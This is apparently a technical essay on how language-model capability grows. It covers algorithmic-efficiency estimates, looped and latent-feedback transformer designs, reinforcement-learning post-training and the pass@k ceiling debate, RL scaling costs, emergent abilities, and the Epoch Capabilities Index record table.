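These figures come from very small models. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. By the 6ND count, the largest transformer run took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the slopes 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 operations fixed. The result ranged from 485 to 35,860.

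The result is therefore better evidence that the gap grows than of how large it eventually becomes. Even the difference in slope could be partly due to tuning, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and much less time doing so for LSTMs. However, the team tuned learning rates for both and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer version it used.

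The short training texts, on the other hand, may have reduced the transformers' advantage. Each sequence was only 128 tokens long, and that advantage tends to grow with more context.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether architecture changes the slope of improvement with scale. Gundlach et al. cite two studies, Hestness et al. (2017) and Bansal et al. (2022), that found little change in slope between architectures or training methods. Several theories also attribute the slope mainly to the data. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs on speech data, which agrees with the new result. These findings can be compatible if most design changes don't affect the slope but a few, such as replacing the LSTM, do.

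The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. If a series of mixture-of-experts transformers were each trained with more compute than the last but were otherwise the same, their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at larger scales. Their gain over a dense transformer would stay at 2. The comparison with the LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything new.

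### A steady rate of progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla law to results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. In this version, each parameter and each token contributes more to performance every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their estimate implies that compute efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023.

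Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. They also warn that some innovations may help only at large scale. But their preferred formula assumes that progress depends on the year, not the amount of compute, so it would give small and large models the same improvement.

The formula matters most for the transformer. In 2024, Ho and colleagues modelled its benefit as a constant percentage reduction in loss and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). At 10^22 operations the estimate was 6.6. Gundlach and colleagues get 352 for a similar change at almost the same compute, because they let the slope differ between architectures. They attribute an estimate of 60 to Ho and colleagues, but that number seems to come from an earlier translation experiment by Hernandez and Brown, which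 Ho and colleagues cite.

The historical data can't easily distinguish between the two accounts, because developers adopted newer methods and larger budgets at the same time, and few people trained very large LSTMs. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the slopes change over time, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as their preferred formula. Controlled experiments like the MIT team's can separate the effect of the method from that of the budget, but only at small scale.

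The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the 2025 reconstruction of 3,360. Data selection, better tokenizers or an inaccurate slope could explain the difference. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill that statistical bias may have inflated the 2024 estimate about tenfold. Correcting for that would reduce it to about 2,200.

For a developer with a model of fixed size, what caused past progress matters more than how large it was. If dozens of small innovations had together produced a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency at every scale, updating the design of an 8-billion-parameter model could improve it far more than training it for longer. The ablations suggest that most individual updates save less than half the compute. A much larger gain may require a change as fundamental as the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a small-scale test might not show how much such a change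 helps.

### Using the same layers more than once

Some newer designs try to get more out of a fixed number of parameters by reusing them. A looped transformer runs a group of its layers several times before predicting the next token. This lets the model do more serial computation without storing more parameters, although each extra run takes as much compute as the same number of new layers would.

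In *Hyperloop Transformers*, Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026) divided the network into beginning, middle and end blocks and ran the middle block three times. An ordinary transformer carries one running list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, while the Hyperloop design carries four in parallel. After each loop, small learned connections control how much of each list to keep and what to add. The shared layers can therefore receive somewhat different inputs on each run, which may explain why the design works better than simple looping.

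The table compares these models with ordinary transformers that do the same number of layer computations. Accuracy is an average over several language tests.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 238 million | 12.5 billion | 14.65 | 41.1% |
| Hyperloop | 136 million | 12.5 billion | 14.40 | 41.6% |
| Ordinary | 991 million | 50 billion | 10.19 | 48.0% |
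| Hyperloop | 580 million | 50 billion | 9.65 | 49.8% |
| Ordinary | 2.02 billion | 100 billion | 8.60 | 52.8% |
| Hyperloop | 991 million | 100 billion | 8.49 | 54.6% |

The Hyperloop models did slightly better with roughly half the parameters, which is useful on a phone with limited memory. They didn't save much compute, if any. On the same hardware, the 580-million-parameter Hyperloop model trained at 354,000 tokens per second, compared with 367,000 for the ordinary model with 991 million.

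Longer training reduced the Hyperloop model's advantage. Zeitoun and colleagues trained the smallest models on 100 billion tokens, about 400 for each parameter of the ordinary model. The Hyperloop model then had a perplexity of 12.19, against 12.15 for the ordinary one. A simple looped model was 0.014 nats behind the ordinary one after 12.5 billion tokens and 0.033 behind after 100 billion. We would expect this if repeated layers don't fully replace unique ones, because model size matters more as the data term shrinks. However, the test covers only one small model size.

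Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this trade-off across 116 training runs. They kept the number of layer computations at 20 and changed how many of them reused the same parameters. They then replaced N in the Chinchilla law with an effective number of parameters:

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_loop is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of times the block runs. If φ were 1, repeating the block would be as good as adding new layers, and if φ were 0, it would add nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

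At equal compute, the models that looped four times had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 nats higher than ordinary transformers. The gap was still 0.061 nats in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest training run in the fit, so looping seems to raise the loss curve without changing its slope much. The parallel connections used in models like Hyperloop raised φ to 0.65, but repeated layers were still worth less than separate ones.

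Zeitoun and colleagues' Hyperloop models beat ordinary transformers at similar compute, which seems better than this law would predict. Differences in tuning or in the details of the connections may explain the disagreement. The larger set of runs is more reliable evidence about compute, but both studies found that looping can save parameters.

Looping also separates computation from storage fairly well. According to Schwethelm and colleagues, earlier comparisons at equal compute found that looped models did worse on tests of knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning. Running a layer again allows more processing of the same information but adds no room to store more facts.

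### Feeding a token's final state into the next

Latent feedback reuses the network across tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use information from earlier tokens, but only as computed by the layer below. A latent-feedback model applies a learned transformation to the top layer's output for one token and adds the result to the bottom layer's input for the next. Even the lowest layers can therefore use what the top layer computed for the previous token.

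In principle, this lets a chain of computation run through every generated token without turning each intermediate result into a word. It would suit the cup problem, though *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* tests prediction and general benchmarks rather than long serial tasks.

Training this way one token at a time would be very slow, so the study approximates the feedback by running a whole text through the network twice. The first pass produces the top-layer outputs, and the second uses them as feedback. To save compute, 15% of training updates skip the first pass, and in the rest, parameter adjustments are calculated only from the second pass. Training takes 20% to 27% more compute per token than for an ordinary transformer. Generating a token takes almost the same compute because the previous token's output is already available, but reading a prompt takes extra passes.

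At a fixed model size and with the same unique data, latent feedback saved up to 48% of the compute needed to match an ordinary transformer's loss. The saving depended strongly on how much data the model had. With a budget equal to two ordinary passes over the data, the results were:

| Unique tokens per parameter | Compute needed compared with an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|
| 12.5 | 8% more |
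| 100 | 15% to 18% less |
| 400 | 44% to 48% less |

When data was scarce, the ordinary transformer did better by using the compute for more passes over the data. Above about 75 unique tokens per parameter, latent feedback did better at every compute budget tested. Most released models are trained at far higher ratios, but the experiments covered only models with 60 million to 778 million parameters.

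The compute saving of nearly half comes from a small change in loss. The study's scaling law treats a transformer with latent feedback as an ordinary transformer with about 1.14 times as many parameters, which slightly lowers the floor that model size sets on loss. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, making an 8-billion-parameter model 1.14 times as large would lower its loss by about 0.008 nats. Doubling its training data from 15 trillion tokens would lower the loss by slightly less. A modest improvement in design can therefore save half the training compute, because more training now reduces loss so little.

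After being fitted only to smaller models, the law predicted the losses of the 778-million-parameter models to within 0.3% and the difference between the two designs to within 0.05%. Its predictions for larger models are less certain because the benefit may grow slightly with size, though the small models provide only weak evidence of this growth. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 unique tokens per parameter, the law predicts that an ordinary transformer would need 1.83 times as much compute. If the benefit stays the same at every size, the figure falls to 1.41.

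When the developer can choose the model's size, the same law predicts that a larger ordinary transformer would have a lower loss than one with latent feedback, given the same data and training compute. The difference is 0.006 to 0.012 nats in every case used for the fit, because latent feedback multiplies training compute by at least 1.20 but lowers the loss by no more than making the model 1.19 times as large would. The larger transformer would also need more memory, and more compute for each generated token. Latent feedback therefore makes most sense when limits on memory or compute per token fix the model's size in advance.

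## How far post-training can raise a fixed base model

Post-training can improve a base model without changing its architecture, size or pretraining. On problems with checkable answers, the gain is often far larger than longer pretraining or a small design change would bring.

Post-training can improve a fixed base model because the model's typical answer can be much worse than its best one. Pretraining teaches the model to continue text of every kind, so after a hard maths question it may write a careful solution, a hasty guess or another question. If one answer in ten is correct, the parameters already hold most of what the task requires, and further training can make correct answers the usual ones. Training can also teach the model to write longer solutions, which allow more serial computation than short ones. Neither change requires more parameters or a lower loss on web pages.

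### Learning from checked answers

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works wherever a program can check an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program scores each answer. For maths it compares the final result with the known one, and for programming it runs the code on test cases.
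3. The training software works out how each score r compares with the rest of the group: advantage = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation).
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The next round starts from the adjusted model. To keep each change small, GRPO limits how far one update can push a token's probability and penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

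Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing directly from a question it never solves, which is one reason to expect the base model to limit what this training can achieve.

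### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. The base is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Training used about 5.3 million of the model's own answers, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. The model's one-answer score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the trained model scored 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records a one-answer score of 71.0%, from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.

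The training took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

The architecture, size and pretraining all stayed fixed in this case, but the model's answers grew much longer during training, so part of the gain came from using more compute on each answer. When DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both answer length and accuracy jumped. The base model's pretraining data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

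DeepSeek trained its finished model, R1, from the same base as R1-Zero but added example answers and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests general helpfulness, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero 24.7. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 and R1-Zero 30.3. The extra training greatly changed how the model responded to users, but these scores show no sign that it added factual knowledge.

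### The claim that the base model is the ceiling

A model's one-answer score can rise because it can solve new problems or because it solves familiar ones more often. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k is the average over all the problems of the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt.

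On a test with two problems, a base model might solve the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time but never solve the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good with one attempt and clearly worse with a hundred.

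In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They took base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and compared them with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of code and visual reasoning gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests were usually already fine-tuned.

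Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so the team read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 hard problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Coding problems are harder to pass by guessing, so the agreement between the maths and code results is more convincing.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning selects among solutions the base model could already produce. They also found that the trained model's answers were probable under the base model, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. The pass@k results are much broader, and are good evidence that this training often makes a model lose rare solutions.

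Even if the base model's abilities set an upper limit on what training can achieve, most trained models would be well below it. When the team compared six training algorithms, the trained models scored 43 to 44 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256. A better algorithm could therefore raise one-attempt scores a lot without teaching the model to solve anything new.

The same network can also be trained to do more than the base model's pass@k indicates. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. It did better than its own base model at every number of attempts. The architecture, size and original pretraining were the same, so the network could have abilities that reinforcement learning hadn't produced.

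### Replies from longer training and later experiments

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, tested longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues, the project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, using several methods to keep training stable. ProRL reported that the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. A model this small may have had unusually much left to learn, so we can't infer from this result how much a larger one would gain from equally long training.

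Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight answers per question. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is roughly 1/8, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on that question can barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so reduce its chances on other questions. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training questions, the average one-attempt score on two maths tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

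The team also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, since a base model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 60% chance of failing all 256.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The team updated the model only on questions where all eight answers were wrong. This can work if the scoring penalises every wrong answer instead of subtracting the group's average, because lowering the probability of the wrong answers raises the probability of other answers. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

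Chen and colleagues then built a method that concentrates training on questions to which the model has given few or no correct answers so far. The table compares it with the base model and ordinary GRPO.

| Test | Attempts | Base model | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
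| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The 10-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, at 256 attempts, the method only matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. These results show that post-training can avoid losing rare solutions, which is a weaker claim than that it can greatly expand what the model can solve.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise or lower coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts, even in the same model. After training on maths problems, Qwen3-14B usually did better on maths with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, training raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training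 data, since adding code to the maths problems reversed the change in coverage on a programming test.

Cheng and colleagues also classified the method used in each answer to 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question than the base model, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, whereas 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model may already have had these methods, since one that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the results to a change in how often the model chooses methods it already has.

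*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that making existing skills more reliable can greatly improve results on long problems, where rare errors add up. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Someone who gave the base model 256 attempts would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't solve the problem, even though it could already do each step and training only made those steps more reliable.

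The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct proof. A ceiling defined by pass@k thus depends on the number of attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position that fits most of these results, in which training mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may add new behaviour near the edge of its abilities.

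### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Khatri and colleagues asked how far the one-attempt score can rise with more training. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total, mostly on maths training for an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured its average success rate on 1,000 held-out questions of the same kind. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

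R0 is the success rate before training, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the asymptote, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the ScaleRL recipe, B was about 2. With that value, the model gets half of its total gain by C_mid, 80% by twice that compute, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. Gains level off much more abruptly than in pretraining, where the Chinchilla fits imply that an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least six times as much data to halve its distance from its loss floor.

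A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. ScaleRL's fitted asymptote was 0.61, and it varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

The team tested many choices separately, and the main results were:

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Different loss function (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Higher asymptote |
| 32-bit numbers in the output layer | Asymptote rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
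| Larger batches of questions | Higher asymptote, slower start |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher asymptote, slower start |
| Updating the model while it is still writing answers | Faster, with a similar asymptote |
| Ways of averaging losses and normalising advantages | Mainly speed |
| More answers to fewer questions, with the same total | Little change in either |

A component that raises the ceiling in one recipe can affect only how fast training approaches it in another. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling barely moved, even without the 32-bit numbers or the new loss function. Those two apparently helped most when the rest of the recipe was weak.

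An asymptote of 0.61 is therefore the limit of one recipe on one set of questions. Changing only the number format moved it by 0.09 with the same base model. More compute meant more passes over the same roughly 52,000 questions, so new questions might have raised the limit further. Because the score is an average over single attempts, it doesn't show whether the model gained or lost rare solutions.

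The S-shape is a useful approximation, not an established law. Cheng and colleagues show that over a limited range, a straight line against the logarithm of compute also describes the results reasonably well, and that the accuracy of such forecasts varies with the training mix and the test. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) adds that a higher score can come from a change in what the test measures. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked box raised the base model's scores on every test, so some of the early gain from reinforcement learning may come only from the model presenting its answers better.

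### What the gains cost

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that these gains will soon become too expensive. Using OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models, he estimates that a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute brings about the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in the compute used on each answer. His essay *How well does RL scale* gives the underlying figures. A 100-fold increase in training raised the AIME score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and its successor o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

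Developers could make such increases because they started from very little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so 100 times as much would be nearly four times the pretraining compute, and 10,000 times as much would be 375 times. Ord expects most further gains from this method to depend on longer reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

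Reinforcement learning takes so much compute partly because its training signal carries little information. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before receiving a right-or-wrong score, which provides at most one bit of information. Oxford AIGI's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning can give a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

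Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both points seem right. Ord's ratio comes from a few charts of one company's models on one competition, and o1 and o3 may differ in more than the amount of training. But the first point addresses only part of his argument, because each new improvement can still cost more than the one before, even as last year's performance gets cheaper.

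The ratio could also change with the method. Several of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested raised the asymptote, and a recipe with a higher asymptote can reach scores that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute.

### What a better base model adds

When an update reuses its base model, the likely gain depends on why the model fails. If it solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning can make success routine, and the gain can be large, as it was for R1-Zero. If it almost never succeeds, the developer may need easier questions that build up to the hard ones, or solutions from a stronger model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that DeepSeek's small models did better when trained on R1's solutions than when trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. If the model lacks a fact, rewarding correct answers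 can teach it that fact only by reinforcing a lucky guess.

A stronger base model seems to raise the limit as well as the starting point. Khatri and colleagues applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. Its asymptote was much higher than the 8-billion-parameter model's, and it overtook the smaller model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scout also differs in architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which advantage mattered most.

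*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that, in maths training, larger models learned more from the same compute and the same number of examples, although the advantage shrank as size increased. An essay on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, predicts that costs will push developers back towards larger base models, because a more capable base would need fewer reasoning tokens per answer and would improve across many subjects without separate reinforcement learning for each.

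Pretraining the same small model on more data is a less dependable way to raise the limit than using a larger model. In the EvoLM experiments, doubling the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining data slightly lowered its results outside maths after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter model did far better in maths with the same amount of pretraining data.

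## What counts as a step-change

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose over thousands of training steps, but someone who compared only the base model with the finished one would have seen a single jump of 62 points. Commercial releases can also make gradual progress look sudden, because developers publish results from only a few stages of it.

A step-change is an improvement between successive releases that is large compared with the usual rate, either for the model family or for the frontier (the best models available at the time). Four things can look like a step-change.

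| What happened | Test |
|---|---|
| A long gap between releases on a smooth curve | Compare the rise with what the usual yearly rate would give over the same time |
| A threshold in the score | Score the same answers with a measure that has no cut-off, such as the probability of the right answer |
| A sudden gain in ability, during training or with scale | Check that the jump survives smooth scoring, closely spaced checkpoints or model sizes, and several random starting points |
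| A break in the trend | Extend the earlier trend and see whether a run of later releases stays off it, on more than one measure |

GPT-4 is a good example of a model released after a long gap. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The two releases were a year apart, and the frontier was then rising by about 8 points a year, so GPT-4 was roughly on trend. Both scores are uncertain by several points.

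### A smooth gain that looks like a jump

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and every one has to be right. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^20. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the task success rate from about 12% to 82%.

| Accuracy per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
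| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the loss per step is −ln p and the success rate on the whole task is p^20, or e^(−20 × loss per step). If the loss falls smoothly, as scaling laws predict, the success rate stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then flattens. Success on longer tasks starts to rise later, so steady improvement can produce a series of apparent jumps on different tests. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself, so it is too pessimistic for models that check their work.

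A jump of this kind still matters to anyone who needs the finished task. It just isn't evidence that the model changed suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that larger language models had and smaller ones lacked, which they called emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the term covers only improvements that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models. Many of these abilities were found with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues counted such an ability as emergent if performance was random up to a certain scale and then rose well above chance.

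Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score might be producing these jumps. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, accuracy and exact-match scores rose sharply with scale, while loss and token probabilities changed smoothly. Real models therefore showed the same pattern as the 20-step calculation.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove the jump for some of the original abilities, but notes that other studies question how general this is. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous scores.

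The best-supported ability that still jumps under smooth scoring is in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. The review describes an analysis of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Before that point, in-context learning had lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats. Nats are a continuous scale, so a cut-off in the score can't explain the change. But the change happens too early in training to explain a jump between two finished models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would pass 5 billion in the first 0.03% of its run.

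Sudden changes can also occur without showing up in the overall loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked the vocabulary that small models produced during training and reports reorganisations that did not appear in the standard loss curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that every ability is improving smoothly. Conversely, a visible jump can follow gradual internal changes. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, gets new ones right. Zhao discusses grokking alongside these earlier gradual changes, known as "hidden progress".

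### Loss thresholds and random starting points

The developmental review also describes a theory in which a model performs at chance on a hard task until its pretraining loss falls below a critical value. If the theory is right, a model's size-limited loss floor could prevent it from learning some tasks. Suppose a task had a threshold of 1.95 nats. With the 2024 Chinchilla constants, an 8-billion-parameter model has a floor of 1.99, so it would never reach the threshold through more of the same pretraining. A 70-billion-parameter model would cross it after about 4 trillion tokens.

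However, a threshold in loss doesn't show that the ability appeared suddenly. Accuracy that follows a steep S-shaped curve also stays near chance and then rises over a narrow range of losses. To tell a sudden change from a steep but continuous one, researchers would need a smooth score for the task as well as a smooth measure of pretraining.

Chance can also create an apparent jump. Suppose that each trained model either has a skill or lacks it, and that 2 in 10 training runs produce the skill at one model size and 8 in 10 at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of finding the skill only in the larger one. Several runs at each size would show that the smaller size can also produce the skill, but less often. Overall loss would be a poor guide to whether a model has the skill, because one skill may affect only a tiny share of the text.

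Few developers could afford to repeat a frontier training run several times. Outsiders usually can't examine closely spaced checkpoints of commercial models either, so they have only the scores of finished releases.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single benchmark is a poor basis for a long series, because, as Epoch AI notes, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The index links them together and used nearly 40 when it launched, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It assigns one capability number to each model, and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark. The relationship is an S-shaped curve of this kind:

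expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. These numbers can all be estimated together when models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks. A small rise in C can produce a large rise in the score on a benchmark whose difficulty is close to the model's capability. In Epoch's data, for example, GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 on the index and solves 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, scores only 3 points higher on the index but solves 19% of FrontierMath.

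*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which uses no information about release dates or compute, so any acceleration in the scores is not built into the fit.

Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known errors in benchmarks. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers and 40% in the hardest. Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it takes the model's best result across settings such as thinking effort, so a rise on the index can come partly from letting a model think for longer.

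The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum, and intends a 10-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* objects that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as IQ points do. Comparing a rise at 130 with one at 160 is therefore risky. Other indices use different units, so GPT-6 Astra's 6-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026) isn't comparable to a 6-point rise on Epoch's.

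A model's score also changes as new results come in. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported an index score of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, Epoch's table listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. Any calculation of a rise should therefore use scores from the same edition of the data.

### The record-setting models

The table uses Epoch AI's published scores, from data dated 1 September 2026. The last column shows how much the score would have risen at the usual rate in the gap since the previous record. That rate is Epoch's estimate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and 14 points a year for gaps that began in September 2024 or later.

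| Release | Model | Score | Rise | Days since last record | Rise at the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | – | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 | 5.8 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 | 0.7 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 | 0.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 | 0.6 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 | 1.4 |
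| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 | 3.7 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 | 4.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 | 0.6 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 | 2.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 | 2.2 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 | 2.3 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 | 1.6 |
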